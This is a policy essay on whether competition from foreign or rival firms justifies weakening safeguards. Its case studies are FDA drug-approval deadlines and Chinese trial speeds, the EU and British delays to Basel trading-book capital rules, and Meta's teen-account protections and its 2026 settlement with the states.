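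A more promising criticism is that the FDA applied one standard to everybody. The FDA said it needed more data because millions of healthy people might take the vaccine. But nursing-home residents were in much greater danger from the virus, and the FDA could perhaps have let them have the vaccine sooner. The risk was that some frail people would die of unrelated causes soon after vaccination and the public would blame the vaccine.

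Russia and China had both dropped the safeguard, so the first premise of the competitive-necessity argument held for them, though not for the nine companies. But neither country could take Pfizer's American customers, because a Russian or Chinese vaccine would also have needed the FDA's permission. The virus endangered the people who waited, and would have endangered them just as much if no other country had been making a vaccine. The government was also already using a milder remedy, paying for doses before the trials ended, which saved time without weakening any test. As for the fifth premise, an early American authorisation might well have pushed other regulators to hurry. The serious case for going faster in 2020 rested on the number of people dying, and the race with other countries added almost nothing to it.

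### The drug lag and the 1992 deadlines

The complaint that American caution in approving drugs causes deaths is much older than the pandemic. In the 1950s the FDA approved most new drugs within a few months, according to the Harvard Gazette (2008). It slowed as it added checks after disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. By the 1970s critics complained of a "drug lag", because some medicines reached patients in Britain and elsewhere in Europe years before they reached Americans.

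By 1991 the average FDA review took 33 months. The next year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Under the act, drug companies pay fees that help fund reviews, and the FDA promises to meet deadlines. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review had fallen to 19 months by 2001. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs.

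In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined whether the deadlines made drugs less safe. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They found that 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box", the FDA's most severe warning, compared with 3% of the others.

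The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the agency's drug centre, added that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter answered that July with a 151-page memo and his raw data. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports his corrected figures, which show serious safety problems in 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

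That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A gap this wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but the two groups may have differed from the start, since reviewers can approve an easy drug early and argue over a doubtful one until the deadline. The two sides also seem to have counted differently, because only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's corrected data fell just before a deadline.

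Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that approvals made just before deadlines led to more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that this study contained errors and ignored obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting for both, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both sides had already taken part in the dispute, as Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study. Whether the deadlines made drugs less safe remains unsettled.

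The critics of the drug lag were right that American reviews were slow and that patients suffered as a result, but their case for requiring less evidence was weaker. The first premise mostly failed because European regulators also required trials, and the third failed because the delay did not send American patients to a more dangerous supplier. Hiring more reviewers was also a milder remedy than requiring less evidence. The fees and the deadlines were introduced together, so it is hard to say which did more to shorten reviews, but only the deadlines gave reviewers a reason to stop before they were satisfied. The fifth premise is hard to judge because American and European regulators had their own reasons for trying to speed up.

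### Faster trials in China

The lag has since reversed. More than half of all new drugs now launch first in the United States, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan published in June by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA. HHS still argues that the country must ease its rules on early trials because China and others run them faster. Karim Mikhail, who heads the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological medicines, repeated the argument in August in the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026). In November the industry's lobby, BIO, proposed a seven-part plan to speed up American drug development and counter China's rise (Wu, 2026, *BIO unveils plan for US to remain biotech’s ‘global leader’*).

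China's share of the world's Phase 1 trials overtook America's in 2021, according to HHS. Clinical Trials Arena's *US launches Operation Trailblazer to strengthen clinical trials* reports that the US share of trials started fell from 49% in 2015 to 33% in 2025, while China's rose from 4% to 30%. It also reports that the average Phase 1 trial takes seven months in China and at least 17 in the United States, and that Chinese trials cost 32% to 52% less. Mikhail compares nine months in China with "up to two years" in the United States, but this seems to compare an ordinary Chinese trial with a slow American one.

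The United States' share of new trials has fallen, but the number it starts may still have risen. If the worldwide number grew by half over the decade, the United States started slightly more trials in 2025 than in 2015.

HHS's own account of the delays also undercuts the case for weaker rules. Before testing a new drug on people, a company files an investigational new drug application (IND), and testing may begin 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency objects. HHS calls this timeline comparable to those in China and Australia. Before this review, companies take 380 days on average to get from requesting a meeting with the FDA to filing the application. Afterwards, ethics review, contract negotiations and other requirements can take up to another 13 months. For a trial with all of these delays, the FDA's 30 days would be about 4% of the total.

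Companies spend part of the 380 days on tests that the FDA doesn't require at that stage. Some submit more than six months of data on how well the drug keeps, for example, when the agency only needs enough to cover the trial. In June the FDA set up web pages and a contact centre to explain what a Phase 1 application must contain. Submitting only what the agency needs drops no safeguard, and the FDA estimates in *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) that doing so can save companies 6 to 12 months.

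Other changes might relax a safety commitment. The FDA has usually wanted toxicity tests in two animal species for some kinds of drug, and it now plans to accept one species, or alternatives to animals, in more cases. HHS defends this by saying that some animal tests provide no useful information about the danger to people. The FDA should drop any such tests whatever China does, but China's speed doesn't make it any safer to skip tests that do provide useful information.

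*FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026) describes a pilot, launched in September, that pairs drug companies with research institutions. Under HHS's plan, these institutions both help to prepare the application and review it. They can include contract research organisations, which earn their income from drug companies, so the FDA will need to watch for reviewers who are lenient with their clients. *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* (Jensen, 2026) reports that HHS is considering the much larger step of ending the traditional system of trial phases.

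Critics have tended to question the remedies more than the goal. Chew and Hauke's *Beyond The IND Clock* credits the HHS plan with some successes but also finds structural gaps. Experts at the Duke Clinical Research Institute's January discussion, *Phase 1 Trials* (2026), wanted faster American trials, but they worried that some foreign trials have weaker standards of consent and oversight, which can also spoil the data. They recommended learning from Australia, where a trial can begin less than 70 days after the company completes its plan. Australia relies on quick ethics review and a simple notice to the regulator, and the experts called its safety record remarkable.

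Australia weakens the first premise because it shows that a rival can be faster without being less safe. China fits the premise better in some fields. HHS acknowledges that the flexible trials China allows for gene therapy and other new treatments sacrifice some oversight and quality control. On the second premise, the United States is plainly losing ground, but lower costs and state investment would still attract companies to China even if the two countries had identical rules.

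Whether the third premise holds depends on which harm is meant. Volunteers in Chinese trials may have less protection than Americans would, and the Duke experts fear that China could eventually restrict American access to important medicines. But the FDA would still protect American patients from unsafe drugs. HHS cites a projection that Chinese companies will account for 35% of the FDA's approvals by 2040, and each of those drugs will have to meet the agency's standards.

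It is too early to know whether other countries will respond to the American changes with further cuts of their own. HHS already says these countries design their rules to lure trials away, which is a reason to expect they will.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because the FDA has more power over its foreign rivals than most regulators have over theirs. The Duke experts proposed that it inspect or certify trial sites in countries of concern, demand individual patient data and proof of consent, and warn companies that it may withdraw permission for studies that break the rules. A company that wanted to use a Chinese trial to win American approval would then have to meet American standards in China.

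## Finance: bank rules weakened or delayed because of foreign rivals

Banking regulators themselves often argue that a safeguard must wait until foreign rivals face it too. A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders. The more capital a bank has, the more it can lose before it is unable to repay its depositors and other lenders. Bankers say that capital costs more than borrowed money, so a bank that must use more of it has to charge higher prices and loses business to foreign banks with looser rules.

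The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which regulators from the main financial centres agree on common standards, exists partly to remove the worry that strict rules will put a country's banks at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. Its standards bind banks only once their own country puts them into law, which the committee can't compel it to do. After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee's members agreed on a package of standards called Basel III. The EU and Britain have repeatedly delayed the part on banks' trading because the United States has not adopted it.

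### The delayed rules on trading

A bank's trading book contains the shares, bonds and derivatives it holds for trading. In 2008 many banks had too little capital to cover their losses on these. The Basel Committee issued a quick fix in 2009, known as Basel 2.5. It then wrote a full replacement, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, which it finished in 2019. Under the new standard, banks can calculate the capital they need in two ways. The standardised approach is simpler but typically requires more capital, as the Bank of England explains. A bank can instead use its own models, as long as they keep passing accuracy tests.

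The committee's members first agreed to apply the standard by January 2022, then gave themselves another year because of the pandemic. By mid-2024 Canada and Japan had applied it, but the United States had not made clear when or how it would.

| Date | Place | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | EU | Postpones the rules from January 2025 to January 2026 |
| September 2024 | Britain | Moves its start to January 2026 |
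| January 2025 | Britain | Moves its start to January 2027 |
| June 2025 | EU | Postpones the rules to January 2027 |
| January 2026 | Britain | Confirms that the rules on banks' own models will wait until January 2028 |
| March 2026 | United States | Proposes its own version, with no start date |
| 4 June 2026 | EU | Keeps January 2027, but lets banks cancel any increase in capital until the end of 2029 |
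| 19 June 2026 | Britain | Proposes softer rules on banks' own models |

American regulators first proposed rules in July 2023 that went further than the Basel standard, which drew wide criticism (Haas, Aguggia and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules to Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*). They started again after what the law firm Debevoise (2026) calls a "significant backlash". The OCC (2026), one of the three agencies involved, says the new proposals would modestly reduce large banks' total capital requirements. The derivatives industry's trade body estimates that they cut the capital cost of the trading rules by 59% for banks using their own models (Bautzer, 2026, *US regulators cut FRTB's IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds*). On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by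 the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

### The EU's power to follow its rivals

Under the EU's law on bank capital, the European Commission must monitor how other countries apply the capital rules for trading. If they deviate significantly, it can postpone the EU's rules by up to two years, and can soften them for up to three. The European Parliament and the member states can block either step. According to the Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), these powers exist because banks can easily sell trading services across borders.

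The Commission had used up both years of postponement by June 2025, so a year later it adopted amendments lasting the full three years allowed. The main concession is a multiplier that each bank can apply to its new requirement to bring it down to the Basel 2.5 level. A bank whose requirement would rise from €1 billion to €1.4 billion can multiply the new figure by about 0.71 and stay at €1 billion. A bank whose requirement would fall to €0.8 billion can use the lower figure. No bank will therefore have to hold more trading capital than it did under the old rules, and some may hold less. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) described the decision as a three-year delay, which is fair for the banks that the rules would have affected most, because the amendments let them avoid higher requirements even after the two-year limit on postponement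 had run out.

A conditional commitment would restore the rules once named rivals applied theirs. EU law sets a condition for relaxing the rules but none for restoring them. If the Federal Reserve adopts its rules in December, European banks can still keep their relief until the end of 2029 unless the Commission withdraws it early. The Commission also decides for itself which deviations are significant, whereas the EU uses a numerical test for industries that might move abroad to escape its carbon price. In June the Commission acted partly on deviations it had not yet seen but considered "extremely likely".

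The EU's temporary power is still better than a repeal, because the full rules return in 2030 unless the law changes, but the Commission intends to change it. *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in May that the Commission would start work on new rules later in the year to keep a level playing field with the United States. *Made in Europe* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that by December trading banks wanted the EU to adopt most of the American framework. If it does, the EU will have used a temporary power to wait for its rival and then adopted the rival's weaker standard permanently. So far the power has worked more like a way out that is always available than a conditional commitment.

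### Whether one delay led to the next

Britain and the European Commission were to some extent waiting for each other on bank rules. Britain postponed its rules in January 2025 to wait for clarity about American plans. Five months later the European Commission (2025) postponed its own, citing further delays in "some major global jurisdictions". The Commission was watching both the United States and Britain when it softened its rules in June 2026. Two weeks later Britain proposed softer rules too, partly because other countries' plans had become clearer.

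Countries that kept to the timetable may also relax their rules. At a conference in September, Bank of Montreal and the Swiss bank UBS, which already operate under the new rules, said that their regulators could still follow the softer American version (Wood 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*).

Delay also made compliance more expensive. To use its own model for a particular risk, a bank needs enough data on real market prices, which it can buy from outside suppliers. The Commission found that suppliers had developed few of these data services because few banks anywhere were using the new models and major countries were late to adopt the rules. It then cited the resulting capital cost as a reason to relax the data requirement.

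This is strong evidence that relaxation spreads, but weaker evidence that each delay caused the next. Britain and the EU were both waiting for the United States and might have postponed their rules without each other's example. Nothing suggests that European delays led the Americans to soften their draft. Some concessions may also be withdrawn. *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Commission will probably drop a discount for banks using the standardised approach.

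The pressure now extends to the output floor, a part of Basel III that the EU has already applied. The floor limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. According to *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026), the American rejection of this floor leaves the EU with difficult decisions. But the United States also plans to stop large banks from using their own models to calculate capital for loans (OCC, *Regulatory Capital*, 2026). A floor matters much less when banks can't use such models, so its absence doesn't prove that American rules on lending are weaker.

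### What the banks stood to lose

The argument assumes that rivals lacked the safeguard, which was true of the United States but not of Canada or Japan. One could therefore check whether Canadian and Japanese banks lost business, but the Commission's reasons for its June decision include no estimate of what European banks would lose. The Commission was concerned about the competitiveness of EU banks and their ability to finance the European economy, and didn't argue that a trade would be more dangerous in an American bank than in a European one. Its reasoning is therefore closer to the self-interested version of the argument.

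Britain's approach shows that milder remedies were available. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026) delays only the rules on banks' own models, which large international traders use most, and applies the standardised approach from January 2027. Some banks asked to keep the old standardised rules for everything their existing models didn't cover. The Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, refused because smaller banks would then face the new rules while those with the largest trading risks stayed on outdated ones, which would distort competition at home. It also refused to exempt a list of complex instruments from an extra capital charge, since that could leave some risks without any capital behind them. The EU cancelled the same charge for several kinds of instrument, partly to keep up with other countries.

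The UK and the EU also differ on how much evidence a bank needs before it can model a risk. The usual minimum is 24 real prices in a year. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP9/26* (2026) proposes 16 for positions that take longer to sell. The EU will accept two prices, although a bank with so few must assume it would need much longer to sell the position, which raises its capital requirement.

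Some changes would make sense even without foreign competition. A three-month-old bond can't have a year of prices, so both regulators will scale the minimum price history to the bond's age. Both will also suspend the consequences of failing a test that compares the daily profits and losses implied by a bank's risk model with those from its pricing system. They suspect that the test sometimes fails good models, although the Authority still calls it "an important safeguard". As with the FDA's animal tests, the decision should depend on whether the test works, regardless of what rivals do.

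It is also doubtful that the rules on models matter much to competition. The Authority found that surprisingly few banks planned to use their own models. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the EU's concessions had done little to change this by October. That could mean the rules are still too strict, as the banks say, or that most banks find the standardised approach acceptable.

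### How much lending moved to other banks

*Does Macro-Pru Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2012) measures how much ordinary lending moves to banks outside a rule. It uses data from 1998 to 2007, when British regulators set a different minimum capital requirement for each bank and changed it over time. The requirements covered British-owned banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not foreign banks' branches, which answered to regulators in their home countries. The paper examines how both groups responded when the requirements changed.

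When a bank's requirement rose, the bank lent less. Foreign branches competing with the affected banks then lent more, replacing about a third of the lost lending. This share corresponds to the substitution rate in the batteries example.

Suppose that a stricter capital requirement makes each pound of a bank's lending 10% less harmful and causes the bank to lend 6% less. If foreign branches replaced a third of the lost lending, relaxing the requirement would reduce total harm only if their loans were at least 7.7 times as harmful as the bank's loans under the looser rule. Even if the branches replaced every lost pound, their loans would have to be about 2.6 times as harmful. Such large differences seem unlikely, since foreign branches had capital rules at home. The calculation leaves out the harm to borrowers who can't get a loan, which is a better argument against high requirements than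 the one about rivals.

The estimate may be too low for trading, because a pension fund can buy the same derivative from London, Frankfurt or New York, while a company in Leeds may depend on a bank that knows its business. Aiyar and his colleagues also measured only lending by branches in Britain, and bond investors or lenders abroad may have replaced some of the lending that those branches did not.

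Regulators have a way to limit foreign banks' ability to undercut a stricter rule without relaxing it. Under Basel III, when a country raises its countercyclical capital buffer during a credit boom, other member countries apply the increase to their own banks' lending there, up to an agreed limit. A foreign branch then gains no advantage from having a different regulator.

### Whether capital is expensive, and for whom

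*The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), by the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, argues that the competitiveness claim confuses a cost to banks with a cost to society. Suppose a bank has €100 of loans and other investments that earn €5 a year, and it pays 4% interest on its debt. With €4 of capital and €96 of debt, it makes a profit of €1.16, a 29% return for its shareholders. With €10 of capital, it makes €1.40, a 14% return. But if the investments lose €5 of their value, the first bank is insolvent, while the second still has half its capital. Shareholders who take less risk should accept a lower return, so capital becomes cheaper as a bank uses more of it.

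Higher capital still costs banks something, largely because governments subsidise debt. Banks can deduct interest from their taxable profits. At a tax rate of 25%, the bank with more capital pays the treasury an extra 6 cents for every €100 of investments, because it has €0.24 less interest to deduct. Banks also borrow more cheaply when lenders expect the state to rescue them, and extra capital reduces the value of that guarantee. On this view, a country that lowers capital requirements to help its banks compete abroad is paying for their success with taxpayers' money. Admati and Hellwig compare it to letting a factory pollute a river so that it can export more.

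Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz replied in *Why High Leverage Is Optimal for Banks* (2013) that bank debt is useful in itself. People value deposits because they are safe and easy to spend, and accept low interest in return. A bank that replaces deposits with capital provides less of this service. DeAngelo and Stulz add that limits on regulated banks' borrowing make it harder for them to compete with lightly regulated "shadow banks". The third premise is stronger for shadow banks than for foreign banks, since a shadow bank may in fact have less capital and supervision.

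Their model assumes that banks can make their investments safe enough to support all that debt, an assumption that failed in 2008. A bank can also raise its capital by replacing long-term bonds with equity, without reducing its deposits. Their argument therefore explains why banks have a lot of debt better than it justifies low capital for trading. But Admati and Hellwig can't dismiss the transition as easily, because the British banks did lend less when their requirements rose, even though they could have sold new shares or paid smaller dividends.

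### One bank that could not stop alone

In July 2007 Charles Prince, then chief executive of Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about the easy loans that banks were giving private-equity firms to buy companies. He expected trouble when the money ran out, but Citigroup was still making these loans.

Prince explained the remark in 2010 to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to investigate the crash. He said that no bank could credibly withdraw from this lending on its own, and that if Citigroup had told its bankers to stop for a year, they would have left. This claim about the second premise is plausible, because a bank can win back a borrower with a cheaper loan but can't quickly rebuild a team that has joined a competitor.

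Prince also seems to have wanted a rule that applied to all banks. Henry Paulson, then treasury secretary, recalled in his memoir that Prince asked at a dinner with bank chiefs in June 2007 whether regulators could order the banks to take fewer risks. That suggests a genuine dilemma, although asking a question over dinner takes little effort. Prince could have put the request to regulators in writing or publicly supported a specific limit.

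The dilemma also explains less of Citigroup's conduct than people often suppose. The bank's worst losses came from securities backed by risky mortgages. Prince told the commission that he didn't know before September 2007 that Citigroup's investment bank had kept tens of billions of dollars of them. Competitive pressure can't have persuaded him to accept a risk he didn't know about.

American regulators later tried to restrain this kind of company lending, issuing guidance against the riskiest loans in 2013. The economists Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos found that large banks cut back and that lenders outside the banking system took over some of the business. They found no sign that these lenders had looser standards, which counts against the third premise. But these lenders also borrowed more from banks, so some of the risk may have returned to the banks.

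### The investment banks and the 2004 rule

According to a popular story about the 2008 financial crisis, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American brokers, gave in to the big investment banks in 2004 and abolished a rule that limited their debt to 12 times their capital. The banks then borrowed 30 times their capital or more, and by the end of 2008 Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch had all failed or sold themselves to a larger bank.

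The SEC changed its rule on brokers' capital in 2004, partly because of foreign competition. The EU was about to impose extra supervision on foreign financial groups that had no supervisor for the whole group, and American investment banks had none. The SEC offered to let their brokerage subsidiaries use their own models to calculate capital, as many European competitors already did, if the parent companies volunteered for SEC supervision.

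But the rule had not capped these firms' debt at 12 times their capital. Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC's trading and markets division, explained in 2009 that the 12-to-1 figure was an early-warning level in a method that the large brokers had stopped using decades before. They followed an alternative that tied their capital to the amounts their customers owed them. The rule applied to the brokerage subsidiaries, whereas the famous 30-to-1 ratios describe the parent companies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2009 that some of the firms were more heavily indebted in 1998 than in 2006. The economist Andrew Lo later used the story as an example of how a false explanation can spread among experts.

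The firms' borrowing rose after 2004, and the change may have contributed by lowering the capital their brokers needed. The SEC was also a weak supervisor. Its inspector general reported in September 2008 that staff had noticed Bear Stearns's large mortgage holdings and heavy borrowing but had done little to reduce them. The SEC closed the programme that month.

The foreign pressure in this case was for more supervision. The SEC had no power to make the parent companies accept supervision, so it offered them a looser capital calculation in return. Congress could have given the SEC that power, a milder remedy that would have let it meet the foreign pressure without relaxing the calculation.

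## Social media: protections for teenagers and the fear of losing users

Social media companies often say that one app can't protect teenagers by itself. On 26 August 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, agreed with American state attorneys general to limit how long teenagers can use both apps. The same day, in its *Open letter to TikTok and YouTube to join us in supporting teens* (2026), Meta urged the two rivals to adopt the same limits, because "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". There is better evidence about what users want than about where they go when they leave an app.

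### Users who wish that nobody used the app

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked each student how much money they would need to stop using TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else on campus kept using it. They then drew a sum at random and offered it only to students who had asked for that much or less. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because asking for more than they needed could only make them miss an offer worth taking.

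They then asked students for their price if other participants at their university were also asked to switch off. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at their university to switch off together.

| Average value for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users needed if others were asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
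| What users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| What users and nonusers together would pay for everyone to leave | $43 | $9 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to give up the app alone but would have paid $24 for everybody to give it up. Bursztyn and his colleagues call this a product market trap. People stay on the app largely because they fear being left out, and that fear would disappear if their friends left too. Among users who wished the app didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave this fear as their main reason for using it.

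The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Only 46% of Instagram's users put a negative value on it, so the average of $6 depends on a minority with strong feelings. The students' prices also fit poorly with their stated opinions. On TikTok, 60% of users put a negative value on the app, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. Real money gives people a reason to think before they answer, but a month's break shared with the whole campus may appeal even to someone who likes the app. All the participants were adults, and younger teenagers may feel differently. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media.

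Evidence that users are trapped doesn't show that companies are. If every student left TikTok, the students would be better off, but TikTok would lose them as customers. The students want a common rule, but the company might be in deadlock and want no rule at all. Bursztyn and his colleagues point out that a platform can profit from making it more unpleasant to stay away, which deepens the trap. For example, people without an account can't see comments on TikTok or full threads on X.

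The experiment suggests how a safeguard could cause a company to lose users. Students valued TikTok less when they expected others to leave, so a safeguard that drives some teenagers away could make the app less appealing to those who remain. But fear of missing out also discourages teenagers from moving to a rival app unless their friends move too.

### Private accounts on Instagram

Only approved followers can see the posts on a private Instagram account. In 2019 Meta considered making all teenagers' accounts private. According to Briefly's *Senators ask Meta why it waited so long*, which draws on a court filing, Meta dropped the idea after finding that the change would "likely smash engagement". By 2020 the company's growth team had forecast that a private default would lose Instagram 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against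 the big technology companies, says this forecast was the underlying reason for the decision.

Meta then compromised. From 2021, the sign-up form preselected a private account for new users under 16, but they could easily choose a public one instead. A Meta spokesman said that 8 out of 10 young people had accepted the private setting in internal tests, according to Anchorage Daily News' *As Meta chased younger users for Facebook and Instagram* (2023). Teenagers who already had public accounts got only a notification encouraging them to switch, according to Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026). In September 2024, Meta launched Teen Accounts, which are private by default and limit who can contact a teenager. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

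Competition could explain part of the delay. In 2019 Meta might have feared that teenagers with private accounts would get bored and go to TikTok. But in January 2021 TikTok made all accounts of users under 16 private by default, including existing ones. Instagram followed six months later, but only for new accounts. This sequence fits an assurance game, but it doesn't explain why Instagram waited another three years to change existing accounts.

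The forecast also doesn't show where the 1.5 million teenagers would go. Some might spend the time on TikTok, while others might just use their phones less. Meta would lose the second group even if every app made teenagers' accounts private on the same day, so that loss would result from the safeguard rather than from competition. The phrase "smash engagement" suggests Meta also expected the teenagers who stayed to do less on the app.

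Meta's internal messages do mention rivals. In 2016, when Snapchat had briefly overtaken Instagram in popularity, an internal email said the company's overall goal was "total teen time spent", according to Daily Citizen's *Zuckerberg Implicated in Meta's Failures to Protect Children*, which relays reporting by the *New York Times*. The email shows that Meta competed hard for teenagers, but not that private accounts would have sent them to Snapchat. In July 2020 an employee who had heard that child grooming was common on TikTok asked what Meta was doing about it. A colleague answered "somewhere between zero and negligible", according to New Mexico's lawsuit, which Fortune (2024) quotes. The employee mentioned TikTok as another place where children were in danger, and the colleague explained that child safety was "an explicit non-goal" for that half-year.

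The public-interest version of the argument would hold only if the departing teenagers ended up somewhere much worse. A brief by people suing Meta, summarised by AllMind, cites an internal estimate that private accounts could have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day. If all 1.5 million teenagers lost in the first year went to a rival, each would have to suffer at least 3.6 unwanted interactions a day there to cancel out that benefit. If half of them joined no other app, the figure would be 7.2 for each of the rest. The threshold would fall if Instagram kept losing teenagers year after year, to about 0.7 after five years if all of them went to the rival and none came back. The comparison is crude because the estimate probably counts nuisances along with real danger, but Meta would have needed a comparison of this kind to claim that public accounts protected teenagers from other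 apps.

### What happened after the delay

Testing the forecast requires the number of teenagers who stopped using Instagram after September 2024. Meta instead publicises its own count that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 have kept the restrictions on their Teen Accounts. These users can't loosen the restrictions without a parent's permission, so the figure is weak evidence of what they wanted, and it excludes anyone who quit.

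The timing is more informative, and it suggests that fear of rivals wasn't the main obstacle. That fear should have been at least as strong when Meta acted in 2024, because TikTok was a much bigger competitor than in 2019, although Congress had by then passed a law that threatened to ban it. Meta's legal position had changed more, because dozens of states had sued it in October 2023. Fairplay, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, says in *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025) that Meta also wanted to persuade lawmakers that it didn't need regulating.

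Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* also describes evidence that Meta estimated that hiding the number of likes on posts would cut its advertising revenue by 1%, and then declined to make this the default. One per cent of its advertising revenue in 2020 was about $840 million. That is a substantial sum, but the estimate, like the one for private accounts, doesn't show how much of the loss would have gone to another app. In 2019 an executive asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for 24 staff to work on teenagers' problematic use of the apps and got no reply, according to Daily Citizen. A company of Meta's size could have hired 24 people without falling behind its competitors.

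Instagram also offered teenagers a reminder to stop scrolling, called Take a Break, but they had to turn it on themselves. Michigan Public (2026) reported from the trial that an internal document put its use at 1.8% of teenagers at one point. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified to a lower figure, 0.165%. He said his manager had told him not to worry about it, because the team existed partly to protect the company from lawsuits. If that is right, some of Meta's safeguards had a legal purpose that didn't depend on teenagers using them.

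Meta disputes this history. According to KOAA's *Unsealed court docs allege Meta knew for years about harms*, a spokesperson said that the allegations rely on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions" and that Meta had made real changes to protect teenagers for over a decade. The plaintiffs did choose which documents to quote, and any competent company would estimate a safeguard's downsides before adopting it. A teenager who posts songs or football clips may also have good reason to want a public account. At the trial in August 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected that the states' lawyer was dwelling on one feature among many (Fortune (2026)). He called the low early use of Take a Break "entirely moot" because Meta had made it a default in late 2024. The lawyer replied that Meta had done so only after the states sued. Mosseri was defending what Meta had done, not claiming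 that rivals had stopped it from doing more.

Courts have mostly ruled against Meta so far. It lost two high-profile cases in spring 2026, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). Tubefilter noted that YouTube was also found liable in one of this year's trials. EPIC, a privacy group, puts the judgment against Meta in New Mexico at nearly $1 billion. The states' trial in Oakland, California, began on 18 August and ended eight days later with the settlement, in which Meta admitted no wrongdoing. These cases were about whether the companies had harmed or misled young people, so they didn't resolve whether competition had left Meta any choice.

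### A settlement that gets stricter if rivals join

The settlement requires Meta to keep teenagers' accounts private by default and to mute most notifications during school hours. Some of its other terms depend on what Meta's rivals do.

| Term | If rivals stay out | If rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for users under 18 | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook | One hour on each app |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
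| How long these two limits last | Five years | Ten years |
| Meta's payment, including Texas | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |

The stricter daily limit is a smaller change than it looks because it applies to each app separately. A teenager who uses both apps can still spend two hours a day on them, and loses time only if they would have spent more than an hour on one of them. Parents can lift the limit in either case.

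The settlement is close to a conditional commitment, and a better one than the EU's power to relax its bank rules, because it states what rivals must do for the stronger terms to apply. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), rivals can meet the condition through their own settlements, new laws or verified voluntary compliance. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance. The condition can also fail later if a similar new app attracts at least five million teenagers for half an hour a day over four months. That makes sense if teenagers do leave for apps without limits, but it could also let Meta avoid the stronger terms.

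In its open letter, Meta asks its rivals to accept a common rule. If they join, Meta has to pay $5.3 billion more and accept tighter limits. But TikTok and YouTube would each have to pay a matching sum, which makes them much less likely to agree. If Meta expects them to refuse, it can invite them at little risk. The settlement also names Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as Bansal and Hendrix explain, although Meta's summary mentions only TikTok and YouTube.

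Meta (2026) expects to record a legal expense of about $10 billion for the agreement. At an interest rate of 5%, ten equal yearly payments totaling $12.7 billion are worth about $9.8 billion today, while payments totaling $18 billion are worth $13.9 billion. Meta therefore seems to have counted only the guaranteed $12.7 billion. American companies must record such a loss in advance when they think it probable, so this suggests that Meta does not think it will probably have to pay the rest. The inference would be weaker if Meta had already set money aside for the case.

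Swift and Dinzeo (2026) observe in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* that the structure could benefit Meta by pushing rivals under the same rules while leaving its recommendation business largely intact. That doesn't make the proposal a bad one. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee who now campaigns for children's safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that she agreed with the company about the need for an industry-wide standard, but wondered why it had taken a court case for Meta to reach that position.

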